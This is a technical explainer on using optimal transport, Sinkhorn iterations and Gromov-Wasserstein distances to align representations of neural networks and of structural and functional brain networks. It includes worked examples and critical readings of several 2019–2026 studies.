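# Optimal transport for aligning two representations of one system

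## Transport plans, costs and the kinds of structure an alignment can keep

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest total cost. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781 for piles of earth, and in 1942 Leonid Kantorovich, who worked on economic planning, gave it the form most people now use. It also applies to any two finite collections of points, provided each point has a weight and each possible pairing has a cost. The lowest-cost way of moving the first collection onto the second also gives a way of matching them. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, list uses including image matching, music transcription and the reconstruction of the early universe.

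Neuroscientists and AI researchers use optimal transport to align representations, which means matching the parts of one description of a system to the parts of another. A language model is a convenient case because a researcher can describe the same model in at least three ways.

A model can be represented by its activations, its weights or its answers. Activations are the numbers its internal units produce as it runs, and recording them for a list of prompts makes each prompt a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Weights are the numbers fixed by training, and they can be studied without any prompts. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) treats trained weights as objects of study in their own right, and *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) turns them into a graph. The graph's nodes are attention heads, the components that carry information from one position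 in the text to another, and an edge is strong when a later head reads from the directions that an earlier head writes to. Answers can be collected without access to the model's internals. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a vocabulary of 5,000 nouns. For each noun, the models picked the two most related words out of 16 candidates, and repeated this with new candidates until every other noun had appeared once. The counts give each noun a row of numbers.

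We call each such description a view. The three views have different numbers and kinds of points, and there is no ready-made distance between an attention head and a row of word choices. Transport software will still return a match for any two views once it has a table of costs, so getting a match is not evidence that the match is right.

### Transport plans and their marginals

Suppose one view has n points with weights a₁, …, aₙ and the other has m points with weights b₁, …, bₘ, and that each set of weights adds up to one. A transport plan is a table P with n rows and m columns. The entry Pᵢⱼ is the amount of weight that the plan matches from point i in one view to point j in the other. A plan is valid if

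Pᵢⱼ ≥ 0,  Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ = aᵢ for every row i,  Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ = bⱼ for every column j.

The row and column totals are the plan's marginals, and the conditions on them require that all the weight leaves one side and every point on the other side receives exactly its share. Peyré and Cuturi compare this to warehouses that must ship all their stock to factories with fixed needs. A warehouse may split its stock among several factories. Monge had required one destination per point, and Kantorovich allowed splitting, which is unavoidable when three equally weighted points have to cover four.

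These conditions are weak. With four points on each side, each of weight 1/4, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 one-to-one matches. Each gives a table with a single entry of 1/4 in every row and column, so all 24 have the right marginals. So does the plan that puts 1/16 in all sixteen cells, which amounts to pairing the points at random. Infinitely many other plans are also valid. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) proves in detail, every valid plan in this example is a weighted mixture of at most ten of the one-to-one matches. With 70 points on each side, there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ one-to-one matches.

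So a plan can reproduce both distributions exactly and still match every item to the wrong partner. Any method that only checks whether the mapped points of one view match the distribution of the other can fail in the same way. The marginals determine the plan only in trivial cases, such as when one side has a single point. With two points on each side, one number in the plan can still vary.

### The cost and the ground metric

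Everything else has to come from the cost. In a cost table C, the entry Cᵢⱼ is the cost of matching one unit of weight at point i to point j. The total cost of a plan is Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ, and an optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest total. When both sides have the same number of points, all equally weighted, at least one optimal plan is a one-to-one match, so allowing a point's weight to be split does not lower the minimum cost. Peyré also proves that the evenly spread plan can be optimal only if every valid plan has the same total cost, in which case the cost gives no information about which points to match.

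A small example, adapted from one of Peyré's, illustrates how much the transport plan depends on the cost function. The four points of one view lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and the four points of the other lie at 3, 4, 5 and 6.

- If the price is the squared distance, exactly one of the 24 matches wins: every point moves two steps up.
- If the price is the plain distance, 18 of the 24 tie at an average of two steps. Any match will do so long as it does not send the point at 4 back to 3.
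- If the price is the square root of the distance, the points at 3 and 4 stay where they are, the point at 1 goes to 6 and the point at 2 goes to 5.

The points and their weights are the same in all three cases. A user who picked the square root out of habit would report a different correspondence from one who picked the square, though both would have solved their problems correctly.

Usually the price comes from a distance D between the points of one view and the points of the other. This is the ground metric, a term that Peyré and Cuturi trace to work by Rubner and colleagues in 2000. For a chosen power p of at least one, the Wasserstein cost is

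Wₚ = (minimum over valid plans P of Σᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼᵖ Pᵢⱼ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, Wₚ is the average distance that the weight travels under the best plan. With p = 2, long moves count for more. If D obeys the usual rules for a distance, so does Wₚ, so it is symmetric, satisfies the triangle inequality, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A Wasserstein cost of zero means that the two weighted clouds coincide in the shared space, but the point for "apple" in one view can still lie exactly where the point for "pear" lies in the other.

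The ground metric also assumes that the two views share axes. In the four-point example, flipping the sign of the second axis puts its points at −3, −4, −5 and −6. This changes no distance inside that view, but the squared cost now selects the exact reverse of the earlier match. Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues (2025), in *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport*, note that ordinary transport is sensitive to rotations and shifts in this way, and that it assumes a common space, which images, graphs and other structured data often lack. Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) transport avoids this assumption by comparing distances inside one view with distances inside the other.

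### Inputs, units or features

Before choosing a cost, a user has to decide what the points are. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) represents a layer's activations as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. The points can be the rows, which represent inputs, or the columns, which represent each neuron by its responses to all the inputs. These choices lead to different matching problems.

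**Inputs.** For inputs to a single model, the researcher nearly always knows the pairing, because the same prompt produced both the activation and the answer. In the data of Schiekiera and colleagues, for example, the noun "dog" has both a hidden-state vector (its activation at some layer) and a row of word choices. The study therefore uses no transport. It uses representational similarity analysis (RSA), computing how similar each pair of nouns is in each view and correlating the two lists over 500,000 sampled pairs. Two different models that receive the same inputs also have paired rows. Data are unpaired when the views come from separate sources, such as a collection of photographs and a collection of texts with no captions to link them. Running transport on paired inputs mostly discards information, but it can serve as a test if the researcher hides the pairing, computes a plan, and counts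 how many items are matched to themselves.

**Units.** Units are neurons, attention heads and other parts of the network. Within one model, they also come paired. Li and colleagues build one graph of heads from the weights and another from correlations in the heads' activity over a large body of text, and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B are the same nodes in both. Between two models, however, the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so neuron 12 in one has no special relation to neuron 12 in the other.

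In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) treat matching neurons across two networks as a transport problem. Each neuron in a network of N neurons gets weight 1/N, and the transport cost of pairing two neurons is the squared distance between their responses to the same inputs. The result is a 2-Wasserstein distance that works for networks of unequal size. The distance between responses can serve as a ground metric only because both networks see the same inputs. Otherwise, the response vectors would have no common axes.

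The marginals fix the column totals, which prevents a few neurons in a large network from serving as partners for every neuron in the other network. Without this constraint, matching each neuron to its best partner makes large networks look similar to everything. Khosla and Williams show this with two networks of three neurons whose responses are entirely uncorrelated, and a third with six neurons. Best-partner matching gives both small networks a perfect score against the third, even though their score against each other is zero.

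A feature is a property that a model represents, often along a direction spread over many neurons. To find features, researchers train sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few components from a long list. Each component, called a latent, has a direction and is active on certain inputs. Two autoencoders with different random starts produce different lists, and we aren't told which latents match. One latent in the first list may correspond to several in the second.

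Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, match such lists with a transport plan whose marginals are energies, meaning that each latent's weight is proportional to its mean squared activation. Suppose a latent splits into two, with 70% of its energy going to one part and 30% to the other. If these three were the only latents, every valid plan would divide the weight in the same proportions, whereas equal weights would force an even division. In a full list, weight can also move between these latents and others, so the plan shows the split less clearly. The choice of weights, like the choice of cost, is a modelling decision. Features from different layers have directions in different spaces, so *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) first projects them into a shared reference space.

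Transport is needed, then, mainly for units or features of separately trained networks and for inputs from separate sources.

### What an alignment might keep

People who say that an alignment "preserves structure" can mean quite different things by it. At least six are in use.

| Kind of structure | An alignment keeps it when |
|---|---|
| Pairwise distances | the partners of two points are as far apart as the points themselves |
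| Clusters | points that form a group have partners that form a group |
| Nearest neighbours | the points closest to an item have partners closest to that item's partner |
| Identity of items | each item's partner is the same item in the other view |
| Directions | a neuron, or a direction with a meaning, has a partner that responds in the same way |
| Causal role | altering a part changes the model's output as altering its partner does |

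If a one-to-one match keeps all pairwise distances exactly, it also keeps nearest neighbours and any clusters computed from the distances. Keeping neighbours doesn't guarantee keeping distances, since doubling every activation changes all the distances but leaves each point's neighbours the same. With real data, the match keeps distances only approximately, so it may not keep all the nearest neighbours. Each of the 5,000 nouns used by Schiekiera and colleagues has 4,999 distances to other nouns but only a handful of close neighbours, so the correlation over all pairs can be high even when the match preserves neighbours poorly. Schiekiera and colleagues report neighbour overlap separately.

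Klabunde and colleagues point out that rotating a cloud of activations preserves every distance and angle between inputs, so distances do not determine directions. But a rotation mixes the neurons, and Khosla and Williams use this to show that many different sets of single-neuron responses produce the same geometry. RSA with the usual distances and the related score centred kernel alignment (CKA) cannot tell these sets apart. For a user who cares about individual neurons, this is a reason to treat the neurons as the points to be aligned, as *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) does for both artificial networks and brains. Distances also do not always identify individual items, because if two items have the same distances to everything else, swapping them does not change the transport cost.

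Causal role is the hardest kind of structure to get from geometry. According to Klabunde and colleagues, representations that seem similar can yield different outputs, and models with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations. The only fairly safe inference is that if the outputs differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.

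Suvorikova and colleagues make the problem exact for latents. They define three similarities, each of which can supply the cost of a transport plan: by direction, by activation pattern, and by the change in output when one removes the latent. Direction and activation pattern turn out not to constrain each other at all. Two latents can point the same way and never be active on the same input, or be active in perfect step and point in perpendicular directions. If the output depends linearly on the activations, then

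causal similarity = activation similarity × cosine of the angle between the two directions' effects on the output.

Two latents that are never active together therefore have a causal similarity of zero, however well their directions agree. Perpendicular directions can still have the same effect on the output. In a nonlinear network, a direction's effect can vary from input to input, and the causal similarity then no longer splits into these two factors. For small changes, the size of the causal similarity still cannot exceed a version of the activation similarity that gives more weight to inputs on which the two directions strongly affect the output. A plan with activation similarity as its cost may thus pair two latents that are always active together but push the output in opposite ways, and the plan's total cost would not show this.

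## Aligning structural and functional brain networks

Neuroscientists often describe one brain with two graphs that have the same nodes but different edges. The nodes are a fixed set of brain regions defined by an atlas, with 68 to 463 regions in the studies below.

In a structural brain network, an edge represents a physical connection between two regions. Researchers use diffusion MRI, which measures the movement of water through tissue, to reconstruct the likely paths of nerve fibres. They then count the reconstructed fibres between each pair of regions. Edges in a functional network represent correlated activity, usually weighted by the Pearson correlation between two regions' functional MRI signals, which are related to blood oxygen and recorded over several minutes.

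Brain regions with strong wiring between them tend to be active together. Two regions with no direct connection can still have correlated activity because signals reach both through other regions. Structural connectivity rarely accounts for more than half of the variance in functional connectivity, according to *Enhanced brain structure-function tethering in transmodal cortex revealed by high-frequency eigenmodes* (2023). *Group-common and individual-specific effects of structure–function coupling in human brain networks* describes the agreement between structural and functional connectivity as higher in the primary sensory and motor cortex than in the higher-order association cortex.

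Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure function. In *Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain*, Liu, Luppi and colleagues (2025) computed functional connectivity for 326 people with 239 different statistics. Structural connectivity explained from none to a quarter of the variance in functional connectivity, depending on the statistic. Precision-based statistics, which remove the influence that two regions share with the rest of the network, were among those with the closest match to structure. Liu and colleagues point out that functional connectivity has no straightforward ground truth because it is a statistical construct, not a physical thing. A poor match between the structural and functional graphs may therefore be due to the brain itself or to the choice of statistic.

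Each graph is a square table with one row and one column per region. A region's row in the structural table lists its fibre counts to every other region, and its row in the functional table lists its correlations with the same regions in the same order. The rows can therefore be compared directly, and the correct match is known because each region corresponds to itself. The same is true of the two graphs of attention heads that Li and colleagues build from one language model.

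### How EDT-PA uses transport

In *Evolvable Graph Diffusion Optimal Transport with Pattern-Specific Alignment for Brain Connectome Modeling*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compute a match between the two graphs to improve diagnosis, even though the match is already known. They argue that the graphs are organised so differently that combining them directly may distort both. Their neural network, EDT-PA, takes the two graphs of one person's brain and predicts whether the person has a disorder, using optimal transport as an intermediate step.

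**Diffusion.** EDT-PA first adds indirect routes to the structural graph. Let A be the structural table and let M be the same table after rescaling, so that regions with many connections do not dominate. The network repeats the following update four times, with α = 0.3:

A⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = F(α M A⁽ᵗ⁾ Mᵀ + (1 − α) A).

The product M A⁽ᵗ⁾ Mᵀ links two regions more strongly when their neighbours have strong links to each other. The second term retains the original wiring, and F is a transformer that adjusts the result. Another transformer then combines the successive tables with a learned pattern for each diagnosis to produce the final structural table Â. During training, the network selects this pattern using the person's true diagnosis, and at test time it estimates the pattern from A. Â is therefore a structural graph that training has shaped to separate patients from controls, and no longer a measurement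 of wiring.

**Similarity of node features.** On the functional side, each region starts with its functional correlations as features. A graph transformer joins these to the features of the region's structural neighbours, and produces a table H with one row per region. The cosine similarity between two rows is then

Sᵢⱼ = (Hᵢ · Hⱼ) / (|Hᵢ| |Hⱼ|).

The table S serves as the functional view, although structural information has already gone into it.

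**Cost.** The cost of matching region i in the structural view to region j in the functional view is the cosine distance between their rows:

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(Âᵢ, Sⱼ).

This is ordinary transport, with a direct cost between the points of the two views. The rows share axes because column k refers to the same region in both tables. The calculation uses this known correspondence between columns to look for one between rows, so it would not work unmodified on two views whose nodes have no shared labels.

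**Update.** From these costs, EDT-PA computes a transport plan T*, and uses it to revise the features:

H* = T*H + H.

Each region keeps its own features and adds a weighted sum of the features of the regions that the plan matches to it. If all N regions have equal weight and a perfect plan matches each region only to itself, T* has 1/N along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and H* is (1 + 1/N)H. This scales every feature by the same factor, which later layers can easily undo, so a perfect match would add no information. Anything the step contributes to diagnosis must therefore come from mixing the features of different regions. With equal weights, the added term is also small, since each row of the plan sums to only 1/N, or 1/264 in the larger of the two datasets. The code may rescale the plan, but the published formula does not.

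After the update, another network combines each region's features with those of its neighbours, and a classifier predicts the diagnosis from the average of these combined features over all regions. Training minimises only the error in the diagnosis, with no penalty for matching a region to the wrong partner.

### The entropy term and Sinkhorn iterations

EDT-PA does not look for the plan with the lowest cost. It minimises

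Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ − ε Z(T), where Z(T) = −Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ log Tᵢⱼ.

Z is the plan's entropy, which is larger when the plan spreads its weight over more cells. The parameter ε sets how much this spreading counts relative to the cost. Peyré and Cuturi trace the idea to transportation research, where planners found that real traffic spreads over more routes than the lowest-cost plan, which uses only a few.

For any positive ε, the problem has exactly one solution, and it has a simple form. Let Kᵢⱼ = exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε), so that cheap pairs get large entries. The solution is Tᵢⱼ = uᵢ Kᵢⱼ vⱼ, where u and v are lists of positive numbers that give the table the right marginals. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them by starting with every vⱼ equal to one and alternating between two updates:

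uᵢ = aᵢ / (Kv)ᵢ  and  vⱼ = bⱼ / (Kᵀu)ⱼ.

The update of u corrects the row totals. The update of v corrects the column totals, which usually disturbs the rows again, and the algorithm repeats until both are nearly right. (In the formulas that Sheng and colleagues print, the exponential in the second update lacks its minus sign. This looks like a misprint, because the plan in the same equation has it.)

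A case with two regions shows what ε does. Each region has weight 1/2, and matching a region to itself costs 0, while matching it to the other costs 1. Without the entropy term, the best plan matches both regions entirely to themselves. With it, the ratio of correctly matched to wrongly matched weight is e^(1/ε):

| ε | Weight matched to the same region | Weight matched to the other region |
|---|---|---|
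| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 47.5% |

The blur in a plan depends on the gap between the costs divided by ε, not on ε alone. With two regions in each network, if the correct matches cost 0.50 and the wrong ones 0.55, then ε = 0.1 leaves only 62% of the weight on the correct matches. If all four costs are equal, the plan splits every region's weight evenly at any ε. A plan can therefore be blurred because ε is large or because the candidate matches have similar costs. Sheng and colleagues give their diffusion settings but no value for ε, so a reader cannot tell how sharp their plans are.

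The example with equal costs also shows that a unique solution is little evidence for the matches it contains, because the algorithm returns a single plan even when the data give no reason to prefer any match. Peyré and Cuturi prove the general rule that the solution approaches the most spread-out of the optimal plans as ε shrinks to zero, and approaches the plan that pairs points at random as ε grows.

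A smaller ε gives a sharper plan but usually takes longer to compute. Peyré proves that Sinkhorn's algorithm always converges, and that the remaining error shrinks by at least a fixed factor in each cycle. But the guaranteed improvement per cycle can be as small as the order of e^(−R/ε), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest costs. For R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about one part in 22,000. Wang (2026), in *Effective dynamics of the Sinkhorn algorithm*, proves a much better bound for small ε. The number of iterations the algorithm needs to bring its objective within roughly ε of the optimum grows like 1/ε, rather than the 1/ε² suggested by earlier analyses.

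Wang also found that when ε is small, the plan barely changes for long stretches and then jumps, though these plateaus can be too short to notice in large problems. A user who stops when the plan seems settled may therefore be stopping on a plateau. It is safer to check the row and column totals, and Peyré advises checking whichever of the two the last update did not correct.

A bound that Wang states implies that, for 264 equally weighted regions, the entropy term raises the transport cost at most about 11.2ε above the minimum. At ε = 0.01 that is 0.11, while the cosine distance between two rows of non-negative numbers ranges from 0 to 1. Even a modest ε can therefore allow a plan that differs noticeably from the minimum-cost plan.

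### Results on diagnosis

Sheng and colleagues tested EDT-PA on two public datasets. REST-meta-MDD has 395 people with major depression and 386 controls. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) dataset has 203 people with Alzheimer's disease and 103 controls. For each dataset, they trained the network on 70% of the people and tested it on a randomly chosen 20%. The table compares EDT-PA with the most accurate baseline on each dataset, which was BrainGB for depression and BrainGRL for Alzheimer's disease. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen control.

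| | REST-meta-MDD | ADNI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 781 | 306 |
| Regions | 264 | 148 |
| Edges of the "structural" graph | similarity of grey-matter volume | fibre counts |
| Accuracy, EDT-PA | 0.781 | 0.842 |
| Accuracy, best baseline | 0.727 | 0.719 |
| AUC, EDT-PA | 0.841 | 0.828 |
| AUC, same baseline | 0.838 | 0.741 |

In the depression data, two regions have a strong structural edge if their grey-matter volumes have similar distributions, which can happen even when no fibres connect them. Only the ADNI result concerns fibre tracts.

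The gains in accuracy look solid but not large. On the depression data, EDT-PA's advantage nearly disappears when measured by AUC. On ADNI, each test set has about 61 people (a fifth of 306), so a lead of 12.3 percentage points amounts to seven or eight people. A model that diagnosed everyone in ADNI with Alzheimer's disease would be right 66% of the time, and several baselines do worse.

Sheng and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which ones matter. Removing the diffusion steps lowered accuracy, especially on ADNI. Removing the alignment module mainly lowered AUC and recall, the share of patients the model identifies. This suggests that the module helps with diagnosis, but the paper defines it to include the graph transformer as well as the transport plan, so the comparison does not isolate the plan. A more direct test would keep everything else and replace T* with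 a perfect match, an evenly spread plan or a shuffled one. If a perfect match did just as well, the computed plan would add nothing.

The remaining analyses compare patients with controls. More connections differ significantly between the two groups in Â than in the original structural table, and the ten regions with the strongest differences in each dataset include several that earlier studies had linked to the disorder. Because training shaped Â to predict the diagnosis, one would expect larger group differences whether or not the plan matches regions correctly.

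Sheng and colleagues do not report how much of the plan's weight falls on its diagonal, which matches each region to itself. They also do not measure whether regions that are close in one view are matched to regions that are close in the other. Both would be easy to compute from T* and the two tables. Their evidence shows only that a network containing a transport step diagnoses two disorders better than its competitors, which could be true even if the plan matched most regions wrongly.

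### How often regions match themselves

Osmanlıoğlu, Tunç and colleagues (2019) ran the missing test with a simpler method in *System-level matching of structural and functional connectomes in the human brain*. They used scans of 641 healthy people aged 8 to 22 and divided each brain into 234 regions. They compared each structural region with each functional one by the Euclidean distance between their lists of connections, then used an exact algorithm to find the one-to-one match with the smallest total distance. This match is also an optimal transport plan for equally weighted regions, with no entropy term to blur it.

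On average, only 18.0% of regions matched themselves when the structural graph contained direct connections alone. The best result was 20.3%, with a structural graph that also counted indirect routes of every length between two regions. These figures include only matches that passed a significance test. Random pairing would match about 0.4% of regions to themselves, so the connection lists contain a good deal of information about a region's identity. But the optimal match did not reliably identify roughly four regions in five. The solver found the true minimum, so solver error does not explain these failures.

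Many of the mismatched regions were paired with a region from the same brain system. Osmanlıoğlu and colleagues grouped the regions into eight systems, such as the visual and somatomotor systems, and counted a match as correct if both regions belonged to the same system. This raised the overall score to 51.1%, with 81.0% for the visual system and 70.5% for the somatomotor system. Other researchers also find closer agreement in sensory and motor areas. A transport plan can therefore be informative about groups of regions even when it is unreliable about single ones. Finer atlases gave lower scores for single regions, with 15.5% matching themselves when the brain was divided into 463 regions.

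Accuracy also fell with age (the correlation was −0.26), although the correct match is the same at age 8 as at age 22. Osmanlıoğlu and colleagues suggest that communication in the brain becomes more complex as it develops. They use accuracy to measure how closely structure and function agree in a person, not to test the matching method. Without known labels, a researcher could not tell whether a brain's structure and function differ or the cost function suits the problem badly.

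The 20.3% figure does not carry over directly to EDT-PA, which compares learned tables with a different distance. But it does show that the mathematical guarantees for this kind of alignment cover only the optimisation. Given a cost table and a value of ε, Sinkhorn's algorithm converges to one plan with the right marginals and a cost within a known margin of the minimum. These results do not imply that a region's lowest-cost partner is the region itself.

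### Subnetworks where the graphs agree

A transport plan with fixed marginals must match every region, so if structure and function agree closely only in parts of the brain, it has to match many regions that have no good partner. Gao, Ham and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Sparse Subgraph Alignment for Structure-Function Coupling in Brain Networks*, present OSSA, a method that does not use transport. It looks for small sets of regions where the two graphs agree and leaves out the rest.

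OSSA first divides the brain into communities of regions with correlated activity. Within a community, it searches for a set V of a fixed size and an orthogonal transformation W, meaning a rotation or reflection of the functional table. Let Fₚ be person p's functional table and Bₚ the structural one. OSSA maximises

J(W, V) = Σₚ Σ_(j,k in V) (Wᵀ Fₚ W)ⱼₖ (Bₚ)ⱼₖ.

The score is high when the strong structural links inside V line up with strong entries in the transformed functional table. Everyone in the study shares the same W and V. Trying every set of regions would take too long, so the algorithm lets each region belong to V to a degree between 0 and 1. It alternates between improving W and improving these degrees, then keeps the regions with the highest degrees.

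Gao and colleagues prove a theorem about whether OSSA finds the right regions, which the results on Sinkhorn's algorithm do not address. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the communities are correct and that the true solution stands out clearly enough from nearby alternatives. Under these conditions, with high probability, the score has a local maximum near the true solution, and every local maximum in that neighbourhood selects exactly the right regions. Gao and colleagues do not claim that their algorithm reaches this neighbourhood.

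Simulations by Gao and colleagues suggest that this gap matters in practice. They hid a set of 10 regions among 40 and applied a random rotation to the functional tables of 30 simulated people. OSSA recovered the exact set in 40% of runs, and its average overlap with the true set was 0.861 on the Jaccard index, where 1 means identical sets. Recovery was perfect when they supplied the true rotation, and the overlap fell to 0.205 when they allowed no rotation. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from estimating the rotation. Different random starts often led to different sets, so they run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the highest training score.

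The researchers then applied OSSA to 2,350 participants in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, using an atlas of 68 regions. OSSA identified three communities, and the researchers set it to select three regions from each. On people whose data was not used for fitting, the selected sets scored 10.55, compared with 9.96 for the best competing selection method and 3.82 for OSSA without the rotation. The sets were in the occipital, frontal and temporal areas. When the researchers repeated the analysis on scans from two years later, the overlap with the original sets was 0.928.

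OSSA's selection of regions is stable, but the evidence that the selected sets are special is weaker. Gao and colleagues compared each set with 1,000 random sets of regions that had similar numbers of structural connections, again fitting a rotation to each. Structure and function were more strongly correlated in OSSA's sets, with a median p-value of 0.059. They say that stability does not establish biological specificity and call for replication with other atlases and in other groups of people.

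The rotation also limits what OSSA can show about individual regions. Shuffling the functional labels within a community, in the same way for everyone, is an orthogonal transformation, so W could compensate for it without changing the best score or the selected structural regions. The nine selected regions keep their anatomical names, but the functional pattern aligned with each set blends roughly five to ten regions. OSSA can therefore locate wiring that resembles some pattern of activity in the same community, but it does not match individual structural regions to individual functional ones.

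## Matching by internal distances when the spaces share no metric

EDT-PA can compare the rows of its two tables only because their columns refer to the same brain regions. When two views share no columns, as with the activation tables of two separately trained networks, there is no obvious way to define the cost of matching a point in one view to a point in the other.

Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) transport uses only the distances within each view. If two points are far apart in one view, a good match gives them partners that are far apart in the other. Mémoli developed the theory in *Gromov–Wasserstein Distances and the Metric Approach to Object Matching* (2011) to compare shapes, where the same object can appear in different poses.

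### Metric measure spaces and isomorphism

A metric measure space is a set of points with a distance between every two points and a weight on each point. The distances satisfy the metric axioms, and the weights add up to one. A table of activations becomes a metric measure space once a researcher chooses a distance between its rows and a weight for each row.

Two metric measure spaces are isomorphic if some one-to-one match between them preserves every distance and every weight. In Mémoli's example of why the weights matter, both spaces have two points at distance 1, but the weights are 1/2 and 1/2 in one space and 1/4 and 3/4 in the other. No one-to-one match preserves these weights, so the spaces are not isomorphic. The definition does not use coordinates, so the two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

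Two spaces can have the same list of distances without being isomorphic. Mémoli gives the example of six points on a line at 0, 1, 4, 10, 12 and 17, and six more at 0, 1, 8, 11, 13 and 17. Both sets have the same 15 distances, but no matching of the points preserves them all. In each set, only 0 and 17 are 17 apart and only 1 and 17 are 16 apart, so a matching that preserved distances would have to pair 0 with 0, 1 with 1 and 17 with 17. The other three points are 4, 10 and 12 from 0 in the first set, but 8, 11 and 13 from 0 in the second.

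### The GW cost

Let dᵢₖ be the distance between points i and k in the first view, and d′ⱼₗ the distance between points j and l in the second. The GW cost of a transport plan P is

GW(P) = Σᵢⱼₖₗ (dᵢₖ − d′ⱼₗ)² Pᵢⱼ Pₖₗ.

If we draw two matched pairs, (i, j) and (k, l), at random with probabilities given by the plan, the GW cost is the average squared difference between the distance from i to k and the distance from j to l. The best plan is the valid plan with the lowest cost. Mémoli's distance is half the square root of this minimum, a rescaling that does not change which plan is best. Mémoli's distance obeys the triangle inequality, so it is a true distance between whole spaces.

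When points are matched by internal distances, the penalty for matching i to j depends on where all the other points go. This makes the best plan much harder to find than in ordinary transport, where each pairing has a fixed penalty.

### When the cost is zero

Mémoli's main theorem implies that the minimum GW cost between two metric measure spaces is zero exactly when they are isomorphic. One direction is immediate, because an isomorphism preserves every distance and so the matching it defines has zero GW cost.

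Conversely, for finite spaces, a plan with an objective value of zero must match points one to one and preserve their distances and weights. If such a plan gives positive weight to the pairs (i, j) and (k, l), the distance from i to k must equal the distance from j to l. Suppose the plan splits point i between j and l, so that k = i. The distance from i to itself is zero, so the distance from j to l is also zero, which makes j and l the same point. The plan therefore never splits a point, and by the same argument it never merges two. The match is one-to-one, and the plan's marginals ensure that it keeps the weights.

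This argument does not use the triangle inequality. Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026), in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms*, state the result for any symmetric, non-negative costs that are zero only between a point and itself, so squared distances also qualify. Many solvers add an entropy term to the objective, and they note that the result then fails because comparing a space with itself no longer gives zero.

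Graphs often break even these weaker conditions. In a table of links, two different unlinked nodes have an entry of zero, as a node does with itself. Links can also have a direction or a negative weight. Chowdhury and Mémoli (2018), in *The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between networks and stable network invariants*, extend the theory to nearly arbitrary tables of this kind. They prove that the minimum cost is zero exactly when the two networks are weakly isomorphic. For finite networks, this means one can make them identical by splitting nodes into copies with the same links and dividing each node's weight among its copies.

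*Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenters* (2025) illustrates the simplest case with a single node whose only table entry is 3. Splitting that node in two gives a table with 3 in all four cells, and the GW distance between the original and split networks is zero.

A star-shaped graph shows how this can mislead. Suppose one hub is linked to three outer nodes, each of the four nodes has weight 1/4, and the table has zeros on its diagonal. The outer nodes have the same links and none to each other, so GW transport can merge them. The star is therefore at zero GW distance from a graph of two linked nodes with weights 1/4 and 3/4. *Gromov-Wasserstein Graph Coarsening* (2025) uses this effect to shrink graphs, since merging nodes with identical neighbourhoods causes no distortion. For alignment it is a limitation, because a plan with zero distortion can swap or blend two attention heads that have the same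 links to every other head and none to each other. Replacing the links with shortest-path distances would remove the problem in the star, because the outer nodes would then be two steps apart.

### What a zero-cost match keeps

Suppose one view has three equally weighted points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and the other has three at 0, 2 and 3. Matching them in order pairs 0 with 0, 1 with 2, and 3 with 3. The distances in the first view are 1, 2 and 3, and their counterparts under this match are 2, 1 and 3, so two of the three are off by 1. The GW cost counts each pair of points twice, with a weight of 1/9 each time, so the cost is 4/9.

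Matching in reverse order pairs 0 with 3, 1 with 2, and 3 with 0. This preserves all three distances (1, 2 and 3), so the cost is zero. The two views are isomorphic, and this match is the only isomorphism between them.

The reverse match keeps everything that one can compute from distances and weights alone, including clusters and the ranking of each point's neighbours. But several other kinds of structure can be lost:

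- **Coordinates and orientation.** The match sends 0 to 3 and reverses the line. *Shape Matching using Gromov-Hausdorff distances*, a set of slides, states the general rule for points in a Euclidean space: if all distances agree, a rigid motion carries one set onto the other. Distances therefore determine the points only up to a shift, a rotation or a reflection.
- **Labels.** Suppose the points are "cat", "dog" and "car", in that order in both views. The first view places "dog" near "cat", and the second places it near "car". The true match costs 4/9, while the zero-cost match pairs "cat" with "car".
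- **Causal role.** Suppose a model gives a warning whenever the position exceeds 2.5, and that this holds in both views. The point at 3 triggers the warning in each, but its partner at 0 does not.

In the example with labels, the solver has found an optimal match. The theorem guarantees a match that preserves distances, and this is the correct match only if the true match also preserves them, at least more closely than any other. A researcher with paired data can check this by computing the GW objective for the true match. If another plan has a lower value, a better solver cannot help, because the wrong plan preserves the distances better. Even when the true match has a value of zero, other matches will too if the space is symmetric.

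### What a small cost allows

Real data rarely give a GW cost of exactly zero. Since the cost is an average of squared differences between distances, a low value limits how many distances can be badly wrong, but not which ones. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs whose distances differ by at least t is at most GW(P)/t². If GW(P) is 0.01, at most 0.01/0.25 = 4% of the pairs can be off by 0.5 or more.

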